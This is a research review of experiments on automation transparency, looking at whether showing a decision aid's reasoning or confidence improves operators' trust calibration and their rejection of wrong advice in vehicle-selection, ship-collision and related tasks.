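People often rate a decision aid as more trustworthy when it shows more of its reasoning, but the increase is usually small, and in some experiments ratings did not rise. In most cases where they did rise, people were no better at rejecting wrong advice. None of these experiments measured whether people trusted the aid more on recommendations that were more likely to be right, so there is little direct evidence on whether the extra trust is well placed.

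### What "trust" can mean

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of driving automation, notes that reliance is sometimes called "trust behavior". Neither ratings nor reliance alone can show whether trust is well calibrated, because that also depends on how often the aid is right.

Suppose an aid is right on 90% of simple missions and 60% of complicated ones, and an operator gets equal numbers of each. The table gives invented figures for how often the operator expects the aid to be right.

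| | Simple missions | Complicated missions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's actual accuracy | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Operator's estimate with a plain display | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Operator's estimate with a detailed display | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The operator would probably give the aid a higher trust rating with the detailed display, but their calibration is worse. Their average estimate of the aid's accuracy goes from 5 points too low to 15 points too high, and they no longer expect more errors on complicated missions. If they accept advice whenever they think it is more likely to be right than wrong, they will accept every recommendation with either display, so their decisions might not change.

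Lower trust ratings can also be an improvement, for example if an operator who expected 90% accuracy on every mission learns from the display to expect only 60% on the complicated ones.

### How much do the ratings rise?

The table sets the trust ratings beside the results for wrong advice. All the Australian ratings are out of 5.

| Experiment | Change in transparency | Trust rating | Rejection of wrong advice |
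|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, 2016 | Low to high | Higher on one of two scales | Better |
| *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 2023 | Medium to high | No clear change | No clear change |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 2024 | Low to high | 2.41 to 2.60 | No clear change |
| *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, 2025 | Medium to high | 2.14 to 2.57 | Vehicle choice no more accurate overall |
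| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Experiment 2, 2025 | Low to high | Just short of a significant rise (p = .051) | No clear change |

Mercado and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in separate parts of the agent's work, and analysed the ratings for two of those parts. According to Bhaskara, participants trusted the agent's suggested decisions more with the high-transparency display than with the basic plan. Giving reasons without the uncertainties made no significant difference. Trust in how the agent analysed information did not differ between displays. The researchers had expected this, because the displayed information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong.

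The agent was equally accurate with every display, so better accuracy cannot explain why participants trusted it more. The ratings alone cannot show whether they had been too suspicious of it before or had become too trusting.

Bhaskara also describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues in which trust was highest when the display showed an agent's reasons and predictions. When the display also showed uncertainties, trust no longer differed significantly from trust with the simpler displays. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies, similarly found that transparency raised trust "only to a degree" and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further. This may be reasonable, since a person who learns that a plan is based on guesses has a reason to trust it less.

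In the 2024 Australian experiment, transparency raised trust by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The increase was statistically significant among participants who did not see the aid's confidence (2.29 to 2.58) but not among those who did (2.52 to 2.62). The two increases did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that confidence information takes the place of transparency in building trust.

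The larger increase in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* also appeared when the aid made no recommendations and participants had only the system's information to trust. High transparency then raised their trust ratings about as much as it did when they also received advice. The researchers acknowledge that, when participants received advice, they cannot tell how much the ratings reflected trust in the advice rather than in the information. Ratings for separate parts of the aid's work, like those Mercado and colleagues used, could help to distinguish the two.

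The 2023 experiment also compared medium with high transparency and found no difference in trust. It had about twice as many people using each display, so a small sample is unlikely to explain this result. Reliability affected trust far more than transparency did, with average trust ratings of 3.14 for the 90% reliable aid and 2.30 for the 65% reliable aid, a difference of more than one standard deviation. However, the researchers also described the two aids differently, so some of the difference may reflect the descriptions rather than experience with the aids.

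In the combined analysis in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, trust was higher on average with high transparency than with low. This does not settle the conflict between the 2023 experiment and *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, because neither study had a low-transparency display. The analysis also leaves out the trust ratings from Experiment 1 of *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, where participants used both displays in the same block and so could not rate them separately.

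Some of the increase in trust may come from people liking the display. In the 2023 experiment, trust ratings correlated strongly with ratings of how easy the aid was to use. The paper reports no moderate or strong correlation between trust and either the hit rate or the correct rejection rate.

### Higher trust without better rejection

Mercado and colleagues found that with more transparency, participants trusted the agent's decisions more and also rejected more of its wrong advice, which is the best evidence that such trust is well placed. Transparency also raised both trust and accuracy in the swarm experiment by Hussein and colleagues.

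The Australian results are less encouraging. In the combined analysis, participants with high transparency accepted more of the good advice but rejected no more of the bad, so their extra trust was only partly justified. In Experiment 2 of *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants who could choose their level of transparency trusted the aid more than they did with the low-transparency display, but were not significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

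*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports a similar result from a task in which an 87% reliable aid helped people detect hostile intent. An explanation raised trust from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7, but participants followed the aid about equally often with the explanation (88%) and without it (86%). When the aid was wrong, they followed it 71% of the time, and the explanation made no difference to this rate.

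In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, the least trusting group made the best decisions. Bhaskara reports that trust was lowest among participants who saw only the reason for each suggestion, and highest among those who also saw the age of the report. This ranking is uncertain, because the overall difference in trust between the three groups was not significant and the trend was only just significant (p = .046). Still, a designer who chose the display with the highest trust rating would have chosen one whose users accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw the reason alone.

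### Does transparency work through trust?

Transparency might change operators' decisions by changing how much they trust the aid, as the usual argument for transparency assumes. It might also change decisions directly, by letting operators see whether a recommendation is sound. For example, an operator who notices that the aid has not accounted for the rain can reject its advice without first losing trust in the aid overall.

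General trust can explain only some of the results. People who trust an aid more in general should accept more of its advice, good and bad, which would shift their response bias but not improve their sensitivity. In the Australian task, high transparency has on average shifted bias and improved sensitivity, so at least the gain in sensitivity needs another explanation. High transparency also raised the hit rate without raising trust in the 2023 experiment, which again suggests that general trust is not the full explanation.

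The most detailed evidence on trust and acceptance comes from *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). Participants in a simulation had to avoid colliding with another ship, and an aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. At the end of the session, participants rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale.

In the first experiment, 72 students used an aid that was right on 28 of its 32 recommendations to turn. The correlation between trust and compliance, meaning how often participants followed the aid, was .45. In the second, 56 students used a less accurate aid, and half of them saw its confidence in each recommendation. The correlation was .59 for those who saw it and .67 for those who did not.

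Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that is shared with the other. Trust therefore accounted for about 20% of the differences in compliance between people in the first experiment, and 35% and 45% in the two groups of the second. Pharmer and colleagues consider these correlations low because more than half of the variation was unrelated to trust.

The true relationship may be stronger, because imprecise measures weaken a correlation. The trust score seems to come from a single question. If random error made up 40% of the variation in trust scores and 20% of the variation in compliance, a true correlation of .65 would appear as about .45. It is also unclear whether trust led to compliance or compliance led to trust. Participants rated their trust after making all their decisions, so some may have concluded that they trusted the aid because they had usually followed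 it.

Showing the aid's confidence did not significantly change trust or compliance. With confidence information, average trust was 7.24 and participants followed 75% of the recommendations to turn. Without it, average trust was 8.10 and they followed 72%.

Explaining the aid beforehand, another kind of transparency, may have had more effect. Before the first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told participants that the aid took the rules for avoiding collisions into account. Participants then followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, which went against those rules, compared with 48% in an earlier study. But the researchers had also changed how the aid made its recommendations, so the explanation may not account for the whole increase.

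Other studies have found an even weaker link between trust and behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. As automation became more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as dependence. If this also holds for transparency, changes in trust ratings will tend to overstate changes in operators' behaviour.

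Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 military aviators who could hand over parts of a simulated flight task to automation. The aviators' trust ratings did not predict how much they used the automation. They were more likely to hand over certain tasks, such as managing resources, and more likely to follow a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of trust, but the result shows why acceptance is a poor substitute for a trust rating, since a busy operator may accept advice because there is no time to do anything else.

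People can also behave differently at the same level of trust. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people a drone collision-warning aid that tended either to miss dangers or to give false alarms. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts. But participants obeyed the warnings more often when the aid tended to miss dangers, and relied on its silence more often when it tended to give false alarms. Both behaviours made sense, and an overall trust score would not have predicted the difference.

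### What a rating at the end of a block leaves out

The Australian questionnaires each covered 50 or more missions, so someone who trusted the aid moderately on every mission could give the same rating as someone who trusted it fully on simple missions and hardly at all on complicated ones. Only the second person's trust would help them decide which advice to check.

In the ship-collision experiment, the aid made no errors on easy problems but was wrong on 27% of medium ones and 41% of hard ones. Participants followed it on 81%, 73% and 64% of these problems respectively. Pharmer and colleagues infer that participants learned from feedback that the aid was less reliable on hard problems, trusted it less there and so followed it less. That is plausible, but participants rated their trust only once, at the end, so the researchers could not check whether it fell on the hard problems. They also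 suggest that participants might have been overconfident in their own judgement on those problems.

Nobody has also established what trust score on a questionnaire is appropriate for an aid of a given accuracy. In the 2024 experiment, the aid was right 75% of the time, and participants rated their trust in it at an average of 2.60 with high transparency. That is below the scale's midpoint of 3, but it doesn't establish that they trusted the aid too little.

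Some claims about calibration rest on participants' decisions rather than their trust ratings. The 2023 paper concludes that high transparency improved trust calibration, because participants using that display accepted good advice about equally often from the more and less reliable aids. But they could have done this by checking each recommendation, with no change in trust. Transparency also did not significantly change the gap in trust ratings between the two aids, so the ratings do not support the claim either. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen and Barnes, 2016) also reports that participants calibrated their trust more appropriately as transparency increased. The US results for accepting and rejecting advice fit that conclusion, but they too could come from better checking.

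### How to test calibration directly

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that a direct test of whether trust is well placed has to compare people's trust with independent evidence of how well the system performs. The study had no such evidence and relied instead on people's own judgments of whether their trust was appropriate. These judgments are a weak substitute because people who trust a system too much are unlikely to know it.

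Experiments with decision aids have the evidence needed to judge whether trust is well placed, because the researchers decide when the aid will be wrong. On each mission, they could ask participants how likely the advice is to be right, from 0 to 100%, before they choose a vehicle or receive feedback. The answers would be on the same scale as the aid's accuracy. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) takes a related approach by testing how well users estimate an aid's reliability.

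One way to score the answers is the Brier score, which for a single mission is

(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a lower average score is better. In the invented example at the start of this section, the operator would score about .17 with the plain display and .21 with the detailed one. An operator who knew only the type of mission could score .165 at best. By this measure, the operator's judgement would have worsened with the detailed display even though their trust rating rose.

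To test whether trust follows the aid's accuracy, the missions would have to differ in how likely the aid is to be right, and participants would need some way to notice the difference. The 2024 experiment met both conditions for participants who were shown the aid's confidence (90% or 60%), but it recorded only their decisions on each mission, not their trust. They were more inclined to accept the aid's advice when its confidence was higher. This shift in response bias was about the same with low transparency (−0.17 to −0.48) as with high (−0.29 to −0.57), so transparency did not make their reliance follow the aid's accuracy more closely.

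People's repeated ratings of their trust in an aid can differ from how much they depend on it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured both throughout a colour-identification task. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' dependence on the aid rose and fell with its reliability, but their trust did not differ between the groups.

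Asking about trust on every mission could prompt people to check the advice, so researchers might ask on a random selection of missions and compare decisions on the rest. They could also test whether transparency works through trust by raising trust without changing the display, for example by telling some participants that the same aid is more reliable. If this changed decisions in the same way as the transparent display, trust could explain the display's effect. If it only made people accept more advice, both good and bad, any improvement in telling the two apart with the transparent display would have to come from the information it shows.

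## Can a different design make operators examine advice more closely?

Researchers using the vehicle-selection task have tried four ways to make people examine advice more closely. They let participants choose how much detail to see, displayed the aid's confidence, warned participants when their trust was misplaced, and withheld the recommendation. None made decisions more accurate overall, and withholding the recommendation made them less accurate. Warnings worked better in two experiments on other tasks, where people had a better alternative to the automation or received a specific reason to doubt it.

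### Letting operators choose the detail

Operators can easily ignore details that are always displayed, but an operator who asks to see how the aid works presumably thinks the information is worth reading. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore and colleagues therefore expected participants who could choose their level of transparency to read the extra information more thoroughly and use the advice more accurately. They also expected a higher workload, because deciding whether to ask takes some effort.

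In Experiment 1, participants chose low or high transparency before the advice appeared. In Experiment 2, they could click to see the high-transparency display at any point.

Asking for more detail caused no delay and added little clutter. The researchers had considered including such drawbacks, but people in a pilot study were already more reluctant to ask than expected. Participants in the main experiments were reluctant too.

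| Use of high transparency when participants could choose | Experiment 1 (73 people) | Experiment 2 (88 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of missions | 39% | 43% |
| People who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| People who always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| People who chose it on some missions | 57 | 55 |

Participants chose high transparency more often on missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often on high-risk missions. In Experiment 2, 63% of those who ever chose it said they did so when a mission was difficult, for example when several environmental factors were relevant.

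Letting participants choose the transparency level did not improve accuracy beyond that of a fixed display. In Experiment 1, participants accepted 91% of good advice when they could choose, compared with 88% with low transparency and 92% with high. Their response bias was −0.42, between the −0.30 and −0.48 of the two fixed displays. Neither correct rejections nor sensitivity changed significantly. Experiment 2 had similar results. Participants accepted good advice more often when they could choose than with the low-transparency display, but there was no reliable gain in correct rejections or sensitivity.

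Participants got most of the increase in hits while using the fuller display on fewer than half of the missions. But if choosing to see the extra detail had made them check it more closely, they should also have caught more bad advice.

One possible reason they did not is that a mission's difficulty does not reliably indicate whether the advice is bad. If arrival time has 80% of the weight, the mission looks simple, but the aid can still fail to account for rain on the route and recommend the wrong vehicle. An operator who asks for detail only on missions that look difficult will miss that error. In Experiment 1, participants also had to decide whether to ask for detail before they saw the recommendation, so they could not base that decision on whether it looked wrong. In Experiment 2 they could decide after seeing it, so the timing of the choice is not the whole explanation.

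In Experiment 2, 33 of the 88 participants also made little use of the option. They either always or never chose high transparency, so their display was effectively fixed. Only the other 55 could have benefited from choosing case by case, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may be poor judges of a mission's difficulty or of their own ability. They propose showing a difficulty score for each mission, perhaps based on the participant's own record. However, they hesitate to conclude that participants asked for detail too rarely. They could not meaningfully compare accuracy with and without the requested detail, because participants tended to request it on harder missions. An experiment could avoid this problem by refusing a random share of requests. Missions where the request was refused would be as hard, on average, as those where it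 was granted, so any difference in accuracy would come from the detail.

Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) reported a more promising result in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, where participants could request detail. These participants asked for the fullest explanation on 68% of trials and decided faster than people who had to step through the whole explanation in a fixed order. They also trusted the system more and performed as well or sometimes better.

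That is a good reason not to force operators through every step of an explanation. But it is weak evidence that people examine advice more closely when they ask for the detail, because the comparison was with a compulsory sequence rather than an ordinary display.

Choosing may also increase workload slightly. Participants in Experiment 1 rated their workload higher when they could choose, even though that block had half as many missions as the fixed one. In Experiment 2, which measured workload after every mission, the ratings did not clearly differ.

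### Showing how confident the aid is

If an aid shows operators when it is likely to be wrong, they can save their effort for those cases. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 67 participants saw whether the aid was "highly" confident (90%) or "somewhat" confident (60%), and another 64 did not.

The table averages the results over the low-transparency and high-transparency displays.

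| | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence labels | 88% | 73% | 1.99 | −0.31 |
| With labels, all missions | 89% | 72% | 1.98 | −0.33 |
| "Somewhat" confident missions | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
| "Highly" confident missions | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |

When the labels showed lower confidence in the aid's advice, participants rejected more of it, whether it was right or wrong. The labels seem to have changed how willing people were to accept advice, but not how well they judged it.

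Even without checking more closely, participants could have improved their accuracy by accepting advice more often when the aid was more likely to be right. However, the gain would have been small. With a constant sensitivity of 1.98, a person using the best threshold for each label would choose correctly on about 89% of missions, compared with 87% for a person using the best single threshold without labels. Participants chose correctly on about 85% of missions with labels and 84% without.

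Participants' own judgement was useful when the aid was labelled "somewhat" confident. Each display had 50 missions at each confidence level. On the "somewhat" confident missions, participants chose the right vehicle about 41 times, compared with 30 if they had accepted every recommendation. On the "highly" confident missions, they were right about 44 times, compared with 45 if they had accepted every recommendation, so on average their checking added nothing. But an operator who stopped checking the "highly" confident recommendations would also accept the five that were wrong, which could be a bad decision if one of them might lead to the loss of a vehicle.

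An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had a better result. Pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft were less likely to follow bad advice when they could see the aid's current confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. But some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which was the right choice 75% of the time because the aid was correct in only 25% of those cases. In the vehicle-selection task, the same rule would be wrong on 60% of low-confidence missions. The pilots may therefore have done better because low confidence usually meant the advice was wrong, rather than because they examined it more closely.

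Other evidence is mixed. Bartlett and McCarley had people judge the main colour in images of dots with the help of an aid, and found no benefit from showing the aid's confidence as a rating, a ratio or a percentage. Alarms with several warning levels have helped people who were also doing a second task. The researchers who ran the vehicle-selection experiment suggest that people may depend more on confidence information when they have less time to check the advice.

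In their experiment, the researchers also assigned the confidence labels to match the aid's actual accuracy, but a real aid's labels may be less reliable. If a real aid overlooks rain on a route, its confidence label won't reflect the omission, so it may report high confidence in a bad recommendation. Since people check less when confidence is high, such an error would be especially hard to catch.

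### Warning operators when their trust is misplaced

Unlike confidence labels, which describe the aid, a warning can respond to the operator, for instance by appearing when someone relies too heavily on advice. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* used an instruction to slow down and check the display for this purpose. Every participant used the aid at both low and high transparency, but only some received the feedback.

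High transparency improved accuracy. The feedback neither improved accuracy nor increased the benefit of high transparency, although participants with the high-transparency display had more information to check.

One explanation is that the instruction told people to look harder without telling them what to look for. In the invented mission with rain on UAV 1's route, a participant who follows the instruction still has to notice that the rain symbol is missing from the graph. If they missed this the first time, a second look may not help.

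*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports a drone experiment in which a warning did change people's behaviour. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the road image themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable until a thunderstorm began, and 50% reliable after that. An on-screen indicator always showed the current reliability.

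The software treated repeated use of the automatic inspection in bad weather as a sign of over-trust. When a participant chose it for the second or third time in three checkpoints, a cue appeared. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no cue.

| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, bad weather | Sensitivity (d′), bad weather | Accuracy, bad weather |
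|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |
| Sentence | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |

The group without a cue barely changed its behaviour when the weather worsened, despite the reliability indicator. The group that saw the sentence inspected far more images by hand and was significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them. It also had the highest accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

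These participants improved by doing the automation's work themselves, not by examining its results more closely. In bad weather, people who inspected an image themselves were right about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for the drone. From those figures alone, we would expect accuracy of about 58% in the group without a cue and 73% in the group that saw the sentence. Actual accuracy was 60% and 72%, so the switch to manual inspection accounts for essentially all of the difference between the groups.

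The warning in the vehicle-selection task offered no such alternative. Participants were already making the final choice themselves, so a warning could help only if they then judged the advice better. The drone software also had an advantage because Okamura and Yamada had built in the assumption that people would outperform the automation in bad weather. A real system would have to estimate when people would do better. The results also exclude 78 of the 194 people who began the drone experiment, because they steered off course and ran out of time.

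*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) found that warnings can also make people reconsider advice. In its two tasks, neither involving vehicles, laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of symptoms. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could change their own. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

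Doctors' mistakes varied with their trust in the assistant. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The assistant then adapted to these ratings, giving reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was high and reasons in favour when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause before deciding also reduced their acceptance of wrong answers, but did not stop them from rejecting right ones.

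A reason against the advice gives people something specific to check, which the instruction in the vehicle-selection task did not. But the pauses worked without any new information, so this cannot be the only difference. Participants had already committed to their own answer, and they may have used the pause to compare it with the assistant's. A forced pause is also harder to ignore than an instruction to slow down.

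The method would be difficult to use during a mission because it relied on asking people to rate their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason had to ask because they could not reliably infer trust from behaviour. Each condition also had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

A vehicle aid could give a reason against its own advice without measuring trust. In the invented mission, it could display a note that UGV 2 would be the better choice if UAV 1's time were above 26. The participant would then know that the decision depends on UAV 1's time, which the aid got wrong. With the rain included, that time is 34, so the recommendation is wrong. If the participant instead found that the true time was 24, they would know that the recommendation still held despite the aid's error. Researchers would need to test whether people use such a note to check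 the advice or ignore it.

### Leaving out the recommendation

Some researchers argue that a system should present its analysis and let the operator reach a conclusion, rather than recommend an answer. Operators who are given a recommendation may only look for reasons to agree with it and may feel less responsible for the decision. Strickland and colleagues support part of this argument with computational modelling, which they used to show that people suppress decisions that conflict with an aid's advice.

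In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, participants received either no additional information, a medium amount or a high amount, and each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The displays without recommendations still contained the system's calculations, including its errors. The researchers predicted that the additional information would help most when participants had no recommendation to rely on.

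| | With recommendations | Without recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of whether the information was accurate | 93% | 94% |
| Correct choice of vehicle, all participants | 89% | 85% |
| Correct choice of vehicle, participants with additional information | 91% | 86% |

Participants judged the information slightly more accurately without recommendations, as the argument predicts. The difference was statistically significant (p = .04) but amounted to less than one mission in a block of 60. Without recommendations, they chose the wrong vehicle on two or three more missions per block.

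The researchers see the better judgements as a sign of closer scrutiny. They also point out that, when the system made no recommendations, participants rated their workload higher with additional information than without it. Participants may have examined the information more thoroughly, or combining it into a decision may have been more work without a suggested answer.

Recommendations may discourage scrutiny more than the one-point difference suggests. Being asked about accuracy after every mission probably prompted participants to check in both blocks, so a recommendation might have a larger effect in ordinary use, where nobody asks. Participants were also right so often that they had little room to improve.

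But closer scrutiny did not lead to better decisions here. A participant who finds an error still has to correct the score, compare the vehicles on each capability and account for the weights. If they start from a recommendation, they only need to decide whether the error is large enough to overturn it.

Participants and the aid also did better together than either did alone. Accepting every recommendation would have been right on 82.5% of missions. Participants chose correctly on 86% when they had the information but no recommendation, and on 91% when they had both. The recommendation may have prompted them to recheck their own calculation when the two disagreed.

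Additional information significantly improved vehicle choice only when participants also had recommendations. However, its benefit did not differ significantly with and without recommendations (p = .28), so the experiment does not prove that information is useless without them. The result does not support the original prediction or establish the opposite.

The averages also do not show whether wrong recommendations do harm. The following invented figures for 200 missions match the overall accuracies of 89% and 85%. They assume that people with recommendations accept 94% of the right ones and reject 65% of the wrong ones, and that people without recommendations are equally accurate on all missions.

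| | Mistakes where the aid is right (165 missions) | Mistakes where the aid is wrong (35 missions) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With recommendations | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Without recommendations | 25 | 5 | 30 |

In this example, recommendations prevent 15 mistakes and cause seven. Leaving them out would be better if the mistakes they cause were more than about twice as serious as those they prevent. The example probably exaggerates the harm, because the system's calculations are also wrong on those 35 missions and could mislead people who get no recommendation. Researchers could measure the harm by comparing vehicle choices on the missions where the aid was wrong with choices on the equivalent missions in the other block, which had the same kinds of error but no recommendation.

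## When do the effects weaken, and do they hold outside the laboratory?

On the vehicle-selection task, high transparency still helps people who are short of time, but it does not restore the accuracy they lose by hurrying. In a 2025 experiment, it improved accuracy only for people with higher attention control, and the benefit may take some practice to appear. In other settings, ships' navigators understood an automated system better when it showed its reasoning, whereas Army aviators doing several tasks at once understood their situation less well. Researchers do not yet appear to have tested whether a transparent display helps professional supervisors of unmanned vehicles judge advice better.

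### Twelve seconds instead of 25

Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to choose a vehicle. Many of the correct decisions in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* would have exceeded the shorter limit, because they took about 11 seconds on average under a 25-second limit.

With only 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately, caught fewer of the aid's errors and rated their workload higher. High transparency improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

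Transparency can help people under pressure without eliminating the pressure's effect. These invented figures for the share of correct decisions show the difference.

| | 25 s, low transparency | 25 s, high transparency | 12 s, low transparency | 12 s, high transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency still helps | 82% | 86% | 74% | 78% |
| Transparency cancels the harm | 82% | 86% | 74% | 86% |
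| Transparency stops helping | 82% | 86% | 74% | 74% |

Tatasciore and Loft's result resembles the first row, where an operator with 12 seconds and the fuller display is less accurate (78%) than one with 25 seconds and the plainer display (82%). In a case like this, extra time would improve decisions more than extra detail would.

The experiment is evidence against complete protection from time pressure, but transparency might still have protected operators slightly. Partial protection would be hard to detect. The average benefit of transparency is the mean of its benefits at the two time limits, while its protective effect is the difference between them. If the estimates of the two benefits are independent and equally precise, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average, so researchers would need about four times as many participants to detect a protective effect as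 large as the average benefit.

Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information. For example, people in a hurry may skip comparing the graph with the map and miss a factor that the aid left out.

### A second task

In a 2023 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues had participants do a second task without automated help while selecting vehicles. The result was similar to that for time pressure. High transparency improved sensitivity overall, but it did not make up for the accuracy participants lost to the second task, according to *Adaptable Automation Transparency*.

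Real operators usually have other work to do. The Army aviators whom Vogl and colleagues studied did four simulated tasks at once: responding to warning lights, retuning a radio when they heard their callsign, keeping a drifting circle on a target and managing fuel.

The researchers predicted that a display explaining the automation's actions would lower workload and improve awareness, but they found the opposite. They recommend a plain display by default, with explanations on demand or only in certain phases of flight. They also recommend letting pilots decide when to hand a task over, since the plain display worked best with voluntary handovers.

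The aviators did all four tasks in every session, so the study cannot show that multitasking caused the harm. Explanations might have been just as unhelpful to someone doing a single task. The study also did not test whether providing explanations on demand would help. Letting students choose when to see more detail did not make them more accurate than a fixed display did.

### People differ in how much they benefit

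*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* reports that transparency made people with higher attention control more accurate but did not benefit those with lower attention control.

An average can hide a difference like this. If transparency raised accuracy by six percentage points for half of all operators and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be three points, although neither half gained three points. The average benefit in other experiments may be modest partly because they combined people who could use the extra information with people who could not.

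The paper suggests that the finding may matter for selecting and training operators as well as for designing displays. An organisation could choose operators with high attention control, or give the others a simpler display. However, researchers cannot assign people high or low attention control. People who score well may also be more motivated or better at arithmetic, and those differences could explain some of the result.

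Time pressure, a second task and low attention control all leave people with less attention for the display. But transparency still helped at 12 seconds, so reduced attention does not fully explain the results. Perhaps people in a hurry still benefit from the parts of the display that are quickest to read, such as the labels showing which vehicle is better on each capability. These would help them accept good advice, but finding errors would require a closer comparison.

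### Practice

In Experiment 1 of *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, some participants used the fixed displays first, and others used them after 50 missions in which they chose their own level of detail. High transparency did not significantly raise the hit rate in the first group, but it raised the rate by 0.57 standard deviations in the second. In Experiment 2, the gains in sensitivity and speed were also clearest in the last block.

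The researchers suggest that people need consistent practice to understand the fuller display and find shortcuts for using it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison of early and late blocks in Experiment 1 is between different people, in groups of about 36. Hit rates also rose with practice on every display, which the researchers think explains why the order of the blocks mattered.

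Practice could also teach people shortcuts, some of them bad. A participant might learn to find errors by comparing the symbols on the graph with those on the map, or might look only for the green borders and miss the errors. Both shortcuts would save time and help people accept good advice. An experiment lasting two and a half hours cannot show which habits an operator would have after six months. It may understate the benefit of transparency if operators keep improving, or overstate it if they gradually stop checking.

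### What the vehicle-selection task leaves out

The task is a simplification of real supervision, and the differences could make transparency either more or less useful.

| Real supervision | Vehicle-selection task | Why the difference could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Operators train for the job and may do it for years | Students learn the task in about an hour | Experts may need the extra detail less, or use it better |
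| A watch can last many hours | A session lasts about two and a half hours, with breaks | Tired operators may stop comparing the display with the map |
| The aid may fail very rarely | The aid is wrong on 10–35% of missions | Operators who hardly ever see an error may stop looking for one |
| Several vehicles keep moving while the operator decides | The participant makes one choice between two vehicles | Reading about one vehicle takes attention from the others |
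| Operators may never learn that advice was wrong | The screen shows the answer after every mission | Misplaced trust can last longer without feedback |

Rare failures are especially hard to study. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* used an aid that was right 75% of the time, partly to give the researchers enough errors to analyse. If an aid were wrong only once in 500 recommendations, a participant would need to complete about 5,000 missions to see ten wrong ones, which would take 21 hours at 15 seconds a mission.

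Researchers could show each person a single error late in a long session, but then each person would contribute only one acceptance or rejection. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct rejections from 50% to 60%, they would need nearly 400 people for each display. Among the vehicle-selection experiments in the second section's table that have a published sample size, the largest had 193 people in total.

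Outside the laboratory, an operator may never find out that another drone would have arrived sooner than the one they sent. People may need transparency most when they seldom discover an aid's mistakes, but the experiments do not show whether it would help them judge the aid under those conditions.

### A task where the evidence builds up over time

In the vehicle-selection task, all the evidence stays on the screen. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) tested transparency on a task where participants had to gather the evidence themselves and remember it. The 126 participants, recruited online, each steered a ship among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its movements.

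Participants made between five and 35 moves, watching how the other ships responded, and then named the hostile ship and its behaviour. About a quarter of the ships' movements were random, so no single move was conclusive. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Half of the participants also saw a written reason, such as that Ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

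The aid raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%. The reasons increased trust but did not raise accuracy further or significantly change how many moves participants took (16.5 with reasons and 15.1 without).

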